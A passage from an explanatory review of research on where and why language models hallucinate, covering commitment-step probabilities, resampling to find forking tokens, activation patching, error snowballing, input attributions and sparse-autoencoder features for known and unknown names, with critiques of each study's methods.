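*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) studies the position at which a model emits the first token of its answer, which the paper calls the commitment step. When asked for the capital of France, a model that writes "Paris" reaches the commitment step at the first token, while one that writes "The capital of France is Paris" reaches it at the sixth.

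They wanted to know how much probability the right answer had at that step. The same answer can begin in several ways, so they add up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin it:

M = Σᵥ p(v), for every token v in S

Here p(v) is the model's probability for token v at the commitment step, and S is the set of tokens that could begin the right answer. To build S, software takes every accepted form of the answer in the dataset (usually 5 to 20), adds variants with different capitalization or a leading space, and keeps the first token of each.

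In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, and the model gives these probabilities:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Saint | 0.244 |
| C | 0.131 |
| St | 0.115 |
| Other tokens that fit the right answer | 0.011 |
| **All tokens that fit the right answer (M)** | **0.501** |
| Mos | 0.312 |

The experiment used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The model therefore wrote "Mos", presumably the start of "Moscow", even though the tokens that fit the right answer had a higher combined probability. If the software had instead picked a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, it would have chosen one that fit the right answer about half the time.

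Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if M is at least 0.2. They asked each of nine instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions) 3,000 short factual questions. The Llama models and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and Qwen3.5 is newer. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | First token fits the right answer | First token doesn't fit |
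|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 372 | 81 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 539 | 128 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 663 | 114 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 317 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 479 | 178 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 610 | 170 |

The share of commitment failures rises with model size in both families, even with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.4 instead of 0.2. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models know more but also "misfire more often on what they know".

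### Adam Smith or Adam Levine

In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model's first token fit the right answer but a later one didn't. For example, the model wrote "Adam Levine" when the right answer was Adam Smith.

Suppose a model gives "Adam" a probability of 0.6 and gives "Smith" a probability of 0.05 after "Adam". The probability of "Adam Smith" is then 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03. But M is 0.6, because it counts everything that starts with "Adam", so the model appears to have known an answer to which it gave a very low probability. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that when the first token fits, M can't distinguish this case from one where the full name is likely. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the name would have distinguished them.

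Common first words make this worse. The published procedure doesn't remove "The" from S, so if an accepted answer is "The Beatles", any answer starting with "The" seems to count as support for it. Even in the cathedral example, "Saint" and "St" could begin the names of many other churches.

The scoring also has a problem. Software counted a response as wrong if it failed to match any accepted answer as a substring, which normally means that the response contained no accepted answer. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, 77% and 83% of the failures with a fitting first token also had a fitting second token. The paper's examples are "George Washington Carver" for "George Washington" and "New York Times" for "New York". But these wrong answers contain the right ones, so the software should have scored them as correct.

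The real cases must therefore look different, and some may be correct answers written in a form that isn't on the list. If the list has "12 March 1938" and a model writes "12 March, 1938", the first two tokens match, but the full answer fails a strict comparison.

The cases where the first token didn't fit are better evidence that the model nearly gave the right answer. They make up only 3% to 10% of all wrong answers, compared with the headline figures of 16% to 47%. Shared first words can inflate M in these cases too.

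Competition between spellings, as in the cathedral example, explains few of these cases in large models. Yeom and colleagues compared 128 such failures in Qwen3.5 9B with 840 correct answers. They describe the groups as matched because M was at least 0.2 in both, but they weren't, since an appendix gives the average M as about 0.26 in the failures and 0.79 in the correct answers. The likeliest fitting token had nearly the same average probabilities, 0.26 and 0.78. So its probability was lower in the failures because the right answer had less probability overall, not because that probability was split over several spellings.

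In the instruction-tuned models, choosing the most likely group of spellings instead of the most likely token corrected only 1.8% of these failures for Qwen2.5 72B and 2.4% for Llama 3.1 70B. In the base models, which have no instruction tuning, it corrected 6.7% and 5.7%.

Instruction tuning seems to raise the probability that models assign to the wrong token in these failures. The average rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. It stayed near 0.3 in most of the base models.

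It's less clear that instruction tuning makes commitment failures more common. In Qwen2.5 72B, they made up 42% of the base version's wrong answers and 41% of the instruction-tuned version's. In Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 40% and 47%. The base versions had the higher rate in both families when the threshold was 0.1, and the instruction-tuned versions did when it was 0.4.

### Locating the step in a longer answer

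In a short answer, the commitment step is the first token. To study longer answers, Yeom and colleagues had Qwen3.5 9B answer 500 questions in full sentences and located the commitment step by hand. The token with the highest entropy was the commitment step in only 20% of the answers, and within one token of it in 32%. So the highest-entropy token is a poor guide to where the model chose its answer, even though entropy tends to be high where a false span begins.

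The paper is inconsistent about how much probability the right answer had in these sentences. In the main text, M at the commitment step averages 0.77 in the wrong answers, but an appendix describes it as close to zero throughout them. If 0.77 is correct, the most likely token must usually have been one that fitted the right answer, and most of these errors would be of the "Adam Levine" kind.

### Finishing the answer from every position

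Another way to find the turning point is to have the model finish its answer many times from each position, as Ko and colleagues did with mathematical solutions. This avoids the problem of shared first words because it depends only on the final answer. It also doesn't require knowing the commitment step in advance.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with a version of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The model first wrote an answer by greedy decoding. At each position in that answer, the researchers took every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and had the model write 30 continuations from each. Another model extracted the final answers. The estimated chance of ending in answer a from position t is

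oₜ(a) = Σ_w p(w) × f_w(a)

where p(w) is the probability of token w at that position, and f_w(a) is the share of the continuations from w that end in a.

For the Gleditsch question, suppose the model has written "She" and gives the next word a probability of 0.4 of being "won" and 0.6 of being "never". If 2% of the continuations from "won" and all of the continuations from "never" deny that she received the prize, the chance of a denial after "She" is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 1, or about 0.61. It drops to 0.02 once the model has written "won".

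One question required GPT-3.5 to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Continuations from the first part of the answer most often ended in the correct name, Robin Tunney. At token 34, the model wrote "Mia", and from then on nearly every continuation ended in "Mia Sara", an actress born on June 19, 1967. The model then falsely said that Mia Sara was in the film that the question was about. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" at token 34 completely changed the set of final answers.

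In this case the turning point is also the first false token. But in a mathematics problem, the final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by", neither of which is true or false.

The researchers used a statistical test for sudden changes on about 30 answers per task. They found at least one change in 32% of answers to questions like the one about the actress, 43% of answers to a broad multiple-choice exam, and none of the answers to a simple puzzle about coin flips. These percentages include changes towards the right answer, so they aren't rates of hallucination.

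Many answers have no turning point. If 95% of continuations from the first position are already wrong, and that share hardly changes afterwards, the model didn't choose the wrong answer at any particular output token. The cause is then more likely to be in the question or the model's knowledge.

### How many continuations are enough

Sampling 30 continuations from a position gives a rough estimate of the share that are wrong. If the true share is half, the standard error is about 9 percentage points for one position and about 13 points for the difference between two neighbouring positions. A drop of 20 points between neighbours could easily occur by chance somewhere in an answer of a hundred tokens.

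In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations for each possible token, which reduces these errors to about 3.5 and 5 points. They tested Llama 3 8B and a reasoning model of the same size on 100 multiple-choice questions, and used 1,000 continuations for two of them. For the reasoning model, they resampled at each sentence instead of each token.

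With this many continuations, the estimates changed smoothly from one position to the next, apart from a few sharp forks. Those forks support the idea that a single token can redirect an answer. But most of the jumps seen in smaller samples were noise, so some of the turning points found with them probably aren't real.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. The 2024 method used about a million tokens for each answer it analyzed. Sampling at fewer positions takes less computation but can miss the fork. With 30 continuations, the average error near forks rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the gap between sampled positions grew from 4 to 16 tokens. (An error of 0.16 means the estimate assigns 16% of the probability to the wrong final answers.) Statistical smoothing reduced the error in most places but slightly increased it at the largest forks, which matter most for locating an error.

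The experiment covered only multiple-choice questions, where every continuation ends in one of a few options. To apply the method to a biography with dozens of claims, someone would first have to choose which claim to track.

### Swapping hidden states between true and false runs

Resampling shows which token changed the outcome, but not which part of the model's computation was responsible. Researchers look for that part with activation patching, replacing a hidden state in one run with one from another run and checking whether the output changes.

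Suppose a model sometimes correctly completes "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with "Naypyidaw", and sometimes completes it with "Yangon". A researcher can record the hidden states of a "Yangon" run, then start a "Naypyidaw" run, overwrite one hidden state at a chosen layer and position with the recorded one, and let the model continue. If this regularly makes the answer false, and comparable changes don't, that hidden state carries information that influences the answer.

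*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) applied this to Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small 2024 model. The model continued each of 61 prompts 20 times, and software classified the continuations as true, false or neither by looking for certain words. For 27 prompts, at least two continuations were true and at least two were false. The Myanmar prompt gave 3 true continuations and 17 false. Twelve or thirteen of the 27 prompts (two tables disagree) contained a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe".

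Akarlar then patched hidden states between true and false runs at each of the model's 28 layers, with 24 trials per layer in each direction (three on each of eight prompts). Patching a state from a false run into a true run made the output false in up to 87.5% of trials, at layer 20. The reverse patch made the output true in at most 33.3% of trials, at layer 24.

In the three controls, 10% to 12.5% of outputs were true. One control patched in a state from a true run of a different prompt, another patched in a state from a different false run of the same prompt, and the third sampled the prompt again without patching. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is like a basin, easy to enter and hard to leave.

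### The missing control

All three controls test whether a false run can become true, but not how often a true run becomes false when the patch contains no false state. The obvious control for that would be to patch a state from one true run into another true run of the same prompt.

Even without patching, the prompts mostly led to false answers. Only 10.4% of new samples were true, and the rest were false or neither. If patching a true run merely disrupted it, and the model then continued much as it would from a fresh start, most of the outputs would become false even if the inserted state did not itself favor false answers.

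The full results suggest that something like this happened. Averaging the published figures over all 28 layers gives the following outcomes:

| Patch | Output true | Output false | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| State from a true run put into a false run | 16% | 67% | 17% |
| State from a false run put into a true run | 15% | 68% | 17% |

The two rows have almost the same outcomes. If the inserted states carried the answer, the first row should have far more true outputs than the second. The reported asymmetry arises because a false output counts as a success in one direction and a failure in the other.

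A particular layer could still matter, but the results for single layers are very unstable. The 87.5% at layer 20 was the highest of 28 results. When Akarlar repeated the same patch in two other tests, the rate was between 58% and 67%. For correction at the same layer and position, Akarlar reports four different rates: 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3% (3, 5, 7 and 8 successes in 24 trials).

Patching four consecutive positions raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%, which Akarlar takes as evidence that correcting a false answer requires sustained intervention. But patching a single position gave correction rates across that whole range.

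### Why the runs split at the first token

Akarlar also reports that the next-token probabilities of true and false runs are identical at the first position but differ sharply at the second for 23 of 25 prompts.

Much of this follows from the design. All runs of a prompt have the same input at the first position, so their probabilities there are identical. The software then picks tokens at random. A run that starts with "Naypyidaw" has a different input from one that starts with "Yangon", so the model's probabilities for the next token will differ. Two groups of true runs would also separate if one began with "it" and the other with "the". Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of the first difference rather than its cause, but didn't compare groups of runs with the same outcome.

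One of the paper's examples suggests that the first token isn't always decisive. After the false premise about the Amazon, the true continuation begins "it is called the Amazon River" and only later denies that the river flows through Europe. The false one begins "it has a significant impact". Both start with "it", so that token can't have separated them.

Part of the outcome may depend on the prompt alone. Akarlar trained a probe on the hidden state of the last prompt token to predict how often each prompt would lead to a false answer. Across all 61 prompts, the predictions correlated at 0.78 with the actual rates. But the correlation was slightly negative among prompts about invented people and things, and also among those with false premises. The probe had probably learned to recognize the type of prompt, which helps estimate risk but can't identify the token at which a particular answer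 went wrong.

### How one false token leads to others

Once a model has written a wrong answer, it may invent facts to support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections, with 500 questions on each topic. Both models wrote "Yes" or "No" as the first token more than 95% of the time, before any reasoning.

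When that first word was wrong, a false explanation usually followed. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors, though 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked separately whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it answered no. In separate checks of their own false claims, ChatGPT rejected 67% and GPT-4 87%. The researchers call these later errors snowballed hallucinations, because the model wrote them to fit its first word even though it could recognize them as false.

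A weakness of the test is that all the questions in a set had the same right answer. Every number was prime, and no suitable senator or flight route existed. The right response to the follow-up questions was always "No", so a model that tended to say no would appear to recognize its mistakes. The researchers also didn't change the first word of an answer to see what would follow. When they asked the models to reason step by step before answering, the models made no errors on the senator questions, and error rates fell to at most 10% for prime numbers and 30% for flights.

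In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) collected 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. The answers came from GPT-OSS 120B from 2025, the newer Qwen3.6 27B, and ALLaM-2 7B, which supplied 72 of them. They replaced the first wrong fact in each answer with the right one and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

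But replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact prevented later errors about as well as replacing it with the right one. Among the 97 answers in which the model accepted both replacements, 54.6% had no later errors after the right fact and 60.8% had none after the new wrong one, a difference well within chance. When asked the question on its own, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of 111 cases, so on these obscure questions they weren't suppressing right answers they could otherwise give.

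The drop may also be partly due to how the researchers chose the answers. They selected original answers in which the model had built on its error, but they didn't select the new continuations that way. Some of the improvement would probably have appeared with any new continuation, even one that kept the wrong fact. Without testing continuations that keep the wrong fact, it's hard to tell how many of the later errors the first one caused.

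### Errors that follow errors in long answers

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for snowballing in long answers to the LongFact++ prompts that Obeso and colleagues had used to train their probes. A model with web search checked the claims. In answers from the 2025 Qwen3 models, a claim was more likely to be false if the claim before it was false. The ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest model (0.6B parameters) to 1.71 in the 8B model.

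Some of that rise occurs because the ratio has a lower maximum for models that make more false claims. After a true claim, 74% of the smallest model's next claims were false, so its ratio could never exceed 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35. For the 8B model, only 29% were false after a true claim, so its ratio could go much higher. But the gap in percentage points also grew, from about 6 to about 21. The larger models were still more accurate overall, with 65% of claims supported for the 8B model and 37% for the smallest.

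False claims can also cluster because some parts of a topic are harder than others. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by looking only at answers that contained both true and false claims, but difficulty can still vary within an answer, as in a biography of someone with an obscure childhood and a famous career. An intervention provides better evidence. After a model's first false claim, software adjusted the model's next-token probabilities wherever they differed strongly from those of a larger model. This cut the rate of later false claims by 35% to 74% in six models. However, the larger model may have supplied some of the missing knowledge, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier error.

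Entropy helps little in finding these later errors. In the Qwen3 models, it rose at the first false claim, then fell halfway back within one token. Snel and Oh found a similar pattern in answers based on documents.

Simpler tasks show the effect of earlier mistakes more clearly, because the knowledge required doesn't change from step to step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models made more errors in a long series of simple steps when their own earlier errors were still in the context. Asking the models to check their work didn't fully solve this. Showing Gemma 3 12B, a 2025 model, only its most recent steps helped significantly, but this works only when the next step doesn't depend on older ones.

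*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarizes the same experiments, reports that the effect didn't depend on model size and disappeared when the models reasoned before each answer. Chakrabarti ran all models with reasoning turned off, so the increase with size may not apply to models that reason first.

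## How an unfamiliar name in the question leads to an invented answer

Some wrong answers have no point in the output where they start to go wrong, so the cause may lie in the question. People often suspect that models invent things when the question contains a name or word that was rare in their training data. The first evidence for this was a correlation, and researchers have since tested it by changing the input and the model's hidden states.

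### Inserting an unknown word

Some early evidence came from translation models, which can replace a whole sentence with an unrelated one. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (Tang, Fomicheva and Specia, 2022) studied a Romanian–English model trained on noisy data. The model translated a sentence about a journalist who founded a periodical in 1996 as a statement about a subparagraph of an EU directive.

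The model replaced any token outside its fixed vocabulary with a placeholder meaning "unknown". Human judges tended to give the lowest quality ratings to sentences with at least one placeholder. In the sentence about the journalist, the unknown token was an opening quotation mark rather than a name.

Sentences with unknown tokens may also be harder in other ways, so Tang and colleagues ran a test in which only one token changed. They took 200 sentences without unknown tokens that the model had translated well, and inserted the placeholder at various positions. For comparison, they inserted the common Romanian word "e" at the same positions. They compared each new translation with the original using BLEU, which measures overlapping wording on a scale from 0 to 100.

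The placeholder damaged translations far more than "e" did, especially near the start of a sentence. At the worst position, BLEU fell to about 30. In an Estonian–English model that wasn't prone to hallucination, BLEU stayed above about 50. So an unknown token can trigger a breakdown, but the severity depends on the model. BLEU only measures how much the translation changed, so some of the damaged translations may have been clumsy or incomplete rather than invented.

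Current language models seldom receive an unknown token, because their tokenizers split unfamiliar words into familiar pieces. A tokenizer may split a rare surname into three or four common fragments, and the model has to identify the name from their combination.

### Calculating attributions with gradients

Gradient attribution scores an input token by how strongly an output responds to slight changes in the token's embedding, the numbers that represent it. This score can be misleadingly low when the output has levelled off. If a name has already pushed the probability of an answer close to 1, slightly changing the name's embedding barely changes that probability, so the gradient is near zero even though the answer depends on the name.

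Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids this problem by starting from a baseline that contains no information, such as a blank question. It averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the actual input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the output to explain, such as the probability of "1927". The actual input is x, the baseline is x′, and xᵢ is one of the numbers in the input. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from x′ to x. Software approximates the integral in a few dozen steps, then combines the scores of the numbers that belong to each token.

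Suppose an output equals its single input until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2. The gradient at 2 is 0, which wrongly suggests that the input doesn't matter. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in the output.

With many inputs, the scores add up to the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline. If the probability of "1927" is 0.30 after the real question and 0.01 after a blank one, the tokens' scores add up to 0.29. The token with the highest score didn't necessarily cause the error, which has to be tested separately.

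### Attributions for wrong answers

Tang and colleagues used integrated gradients to score how much each translated token depended on each word of the Romanian sentence. A good translation of "July" should depend mostly on the Romanian word for July. They used entropy to measure how spread out the scores were.

The entropy averaged 3.91 for hallucinated translations and 3.51 for correct ones, but the two groups overlapped a lot, since the standard deviation was about 0.5 in each. Longer sentences can have higher entropy, and Tang and colleagues don't report adjusting for length.

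They then trained the model further with a penalty for high entropy. On the worst sentences, this raised BLEU to 24.5, compared with 10.7 after the same training without the penalty. These scores were calculated by translating the English output back into Romanian and comparing it with the source. The translation of the sentence about the journalist improved, but it still included the claim that her periodical appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union.

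Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, expected the same pattern in language models. In their example from Falcon 40B, a 2023 model, the attributions were concentrated on "town" and "island" when the model correctly placed the resort town of Sliema on Malta. The attributions were spread over the whole question when it wrongly named Robert the Bruce instead of William Wallace as the guardian of Scotland in 1297.

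Even the correct answer is weak evidence for the method, because "Sliema" is the only word in the question that identifies Malta. The pattern also didn't hold across thousands of questions. Attributions were slightly more spread out for false answers than for correct ones on general trivia, but less spread out on questions about capitals, founders and birthplaces.

Snyder and colleagues trained classifiers to detect false answers from the attributions for six models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. Only 11 of the 30 AUROC values were above 0.5. Classifiers that used the models' internal activations scored between 0.64 and 0.82.

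Much of this failure may come from computing the attributions for the first token of each answer, since about 96% of the answers began with a line break. Most of the scores therefore measured what made the model start a new line, which has little to do with William Wallace.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, trained a predictor to estimate from a hidden state at the end of a question whether Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, would hallucinate. Its predictions matched labels from automatic measures 84% of the time, averaged over 15 kinds of task. The researchers then calculated how strongly each input token affected the prediction.

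In one example, the model was asked how many years ago early amniotes (the group that includes reptiles, birds and mammals) split into two groups. It answered 360 to 380 million, but the reference answer was 320 million. The word "amniotes" had the highest score. In another example, the model was translating a Chinese sentence and turned the word for "sparrow" into a person called Maggie. The word for "sparrow" had the highest score in that sentence.

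These gradients explain the predictor's output, not the model's false answer. The predictor may have learned that questions with technical terms often get wrong answers. If so, it would give "amniotes" a high score whether or not that word led the model to write "360". A predictor trained on translation was right on only 37.5% of ordinary questions, so it probably relied partly on cues specific to translation. Ji and colleagues also show only a few examples, and "sparrow" is not a rare word.

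### Why error rates by type of question don't show cause

Another approach is to sort questions by the kinds of words they contain and count the errors. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2025), in *Investigating Symbolic Triggers of Hallucination in Gemma Models Across HaluEval and TruthfulQA*, did this with three sizes of Gemma 2, a 2024 family. They looked for names, numbers, negation, exceptions and "modifiers", and calculated

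hallucinated answers to questions with the property ÷ all questions with the property

For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the hallucination rates on the HaluEval questions were 77.2% for modifiers, 76.4% for names, 76.3% for numbers, and 80% each for negation and exceptions. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, the rates were between 86% and 96%. Lamba and colleagues conclude that such words consistently trigger hallucinations.

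A high error rate on questions with names is evidence that names cause errors only if the rate is lower on questions without them. If a model gets 77% of all questions wrong, it will get about 77% of the questions with names wrong even if names have no effect. The categories also overlap, so a single wrong answer can count as an error for names, numbers and modifiers at once. The definition of modifiers includes verbs, which nearly every question contains, so the "modifier" rate is close to the model's overall error rate.

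Comparing questions with and without names would help but wouldn't be enough, because questions with names may ask about more obscure facts. The best comparison changes only the name in a question. Lamba and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

### Features that mark a name as known or unknown

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the point at which a model detects an unfamiliar name. They collected the names of nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the models for facts about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the names in between.

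The main models were Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and they repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024. Few of the numbers in a hidden state mean anything alone. Ferrando and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a hidden state h as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each dⱼ is a direction, a fixed list of numbers the same length as h, and b is a constant. The activation aⱼ measures how strongly that direction is present. On any given token, most activations are zero. Researchers call each direction, together with its activation, a feature.

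For each feature, they calculated how often it was active on the last token of known names and subtracted how often it was active on the last token of unknown names. They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. They then scored each feature by its smallest difference across the four types and picked the features with the highest scores.

The "known" feature was active on "LeBron James" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the "unknown" feature was active on an invented player, Wilson Brown, and on "20 Angry Men". None of the words in "20 Angry Men" is rare, so the feature must respond to the combination of words. These examples don't show how to find such combinations in a long prompt.

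Songs released after the models' training data ended, 283 in all, served as a check. The "unknown" feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B and 76% in Llama, while the "known" feature was active on 6% and 13%. The "unknown" feature is a useful signal but far from complete, since it was inactive on nearly half of the new songs in Gemma.

In ordinary web text, the features' activations had almost no correlation with the probability of the token, although tokens that activated the "unknown" feature were somewhat less predictable than average. This suggests that the features do not simply track how predictable a token is, even though a famous name is easier to predict than an obscure one.

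### Steering a model into declining or inventing

To find out whether these features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction to the hidden state while the model was running, a technique called steering:

new h = h + s × d

The number s sets the strength of the added vector. They added the vector at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the question. They set s between 400 and 550, which made the vector about twice as long as the hidden state.

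Without steering, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined some of 100 questions about unknown names and invented answers to others. Adding the "unknown" feature made it decline almost all 100. Ten randomly chosen features served as controls. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights, so that no layer could produce it, made the model decline much less often.

Adding the "known" feature had a weaker effect. It made Gemma invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom the model had previously declined to discuss, but overall Gemma declined to answer only slightly less often. Llama didn't decline any less often.

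Steering had erratic effects on the model's answers about one player, Leo Barnhorst. When asked where he was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin, although it had failed every question about him in the initial test. At steering strengths of 200 to 400, the model declined to answer or responded that it couldn't find him. At 500, which is within the range used in the main experiment, it described him as a professional soccer player, though the data set contains only basketball players.

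The features also seem to affect how the model retrieves facts. Early layers gather the parts of a name at its last token, and attention in later layers carries facts from there to where the answer begins. The later layers attended less to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature to a known name also reduced attention to that name, so the model would have less information about the person when choosing an answer. In the 9B model, though, the main "unknown" feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only 1 of 10 comparisons.

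### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of features, traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others, and tested these effects by changing features in the real model.

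When given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, the model wrote "pickleball," although the name is unknown. That is a reasonable guess for a system trained to continue text, because such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. When a user asked the model, as a chat assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it wrote that it was sorry but had no record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to a default that the model learns during assistant training. A group of "can't answer" features is active in any conversation with a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress this group, and the model outputs "Basketball".

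On this account, the assistant declines the Batkin question because nothing about his name turns off its default of declining, so it doesn't need to detect that he is unknown. When the researchers activated the "known" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical".

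Contrary to this explanation, activating the "unfamiliar name" features in the Jordan question wasn't enough to make the model decline. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

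### A familiar name with an unfamiliar fact

The default refusal can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study, the model said it couldn't name one with confidence.

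Several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues reduced the "known" features substantially, the model eventually declined to answer. So the familiar name probably triggered the invented answer. Cheang and colleagues' association errors, which were most common for famous subjects, may arise in a similar way.

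A detector that flags only rare names would miss such errors. To catch them, it would need a signal about the requested fact. Ferrando and colleagues found a possible signal in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an early 2024 model. Among questions the model did not decline, one feature, measured just before the answer began, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature was active in sentences about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as one about a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

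### Testing the features at normal strength

Changing a feature's activation by a large amount can alter a model's behavior through pathways the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026) therefore tested Ferrando and colleagues' features in Gemma 2 2B at the activations those features reach on real questions, in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*.

They first confirmed the original findings. On 800 names, the "known" and "unknown" features separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75. Steering with the "unknown" feature increased the share of declined questions from 33% to 79%. Then, on 400 new questions about unknown names, they set this feature to a chosen value at only the last token of the name.

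| Change to the "unknown" feature | Tokens changed | Change in declined answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at the published strength | End of name to end of prompt | +46.0 points |
| Set to the value that steering reaches | Last token of name | +12.0 points |
| Set to a high but natural value | Last token of name | +1.5 points |

The effect at the natural value was small enough to be due to chance. Che and Li also paired questions about known and unknown names and swapped feature values between them. The model declined to answer 28 percentage points more often for the unknown names. Copying the "unknown" feature's value into the question about the known name reproduced 12% of that gap, and copying the "known" feature's value reproduced 5%. With 148 pairs, neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

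The model may still use these features, because each edit affected only one token at one layer and the same information may be available elsewhere. Che and Li saw this with a direction that controls refusals of other requests. Removing it at one token reduced refusals by 5 or 6 points, while removing it everywhere reduced them by 45.

They also tried a broader signal, the average difference between the hidden states of known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the signal's "unknown" value into questions about known names reproduced 89% of the gap in declined answers, but replacing it in questions about unknown names removed only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. The signal can influence whether a model declines, but models differ in how much they depend on it at that token.

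Other 2026 experiments suggest that detecting an unknown name and declining to answer are partly separate. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly identified invented places such as "Norlandia" but made refusal words less likely. Removing it didn't change the model's predictions. Che and Li cite Vicentino's replication in a Qwen model, in which steering single features didn't improve calibration and removing several features increased hallucination.

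*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports features for the apologetic and polite wording of refusals, but none that marked an invented answer. This fits the idea that models invent answers through ordinary text prediction, without a special mechanism, though a single dictionary of features could easily miss such a mechanism.

The clearest evidence about names comes from another of Che and Li's tests, which changed the name but kept the subject and the question the same. They asked Gemma 2 2B about 500 subjects, using a common name and a rare one for each, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the last token of the common name into the question with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the "known"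 feature lowered it by 0.2 points.

Nearly all of the accuracy gain from a familiar name passed through the hidden state at the name's last token, but the feature that best identified known names accounted for almost none of that gain. The accuracy figures don't distinguish invented answers from refusals to answer, so they show that an unfamiliar name makes a correct answer less likely, but not how often the model invents a false one.

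## Searching the prompt for the word combination that reproduces a hallucination

Testing a rare name is easy because researchers know in advance which token to change, but for most false answers nobody knows which words in the prompt are responsible. The trigger may also be a combination of words, like the title "20 Angry Men", in which no single word is unusual. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) search for such combinations automatically by altering a prompt hundreds of times and finding the words whose presence best predicts the same false output.

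### Measuring an association

The word combinations in this search are subsequences. A subsequence is any selection of tokens from a text, kept in their original order. "Ellen Nobel Prize" is a subsequence of "When did the chemist Ellen Gleditsch win the Nobel Prize?", but "Prize Nobel" is not. The false part of an answer can also be a subsequence, such as "won … 1927".

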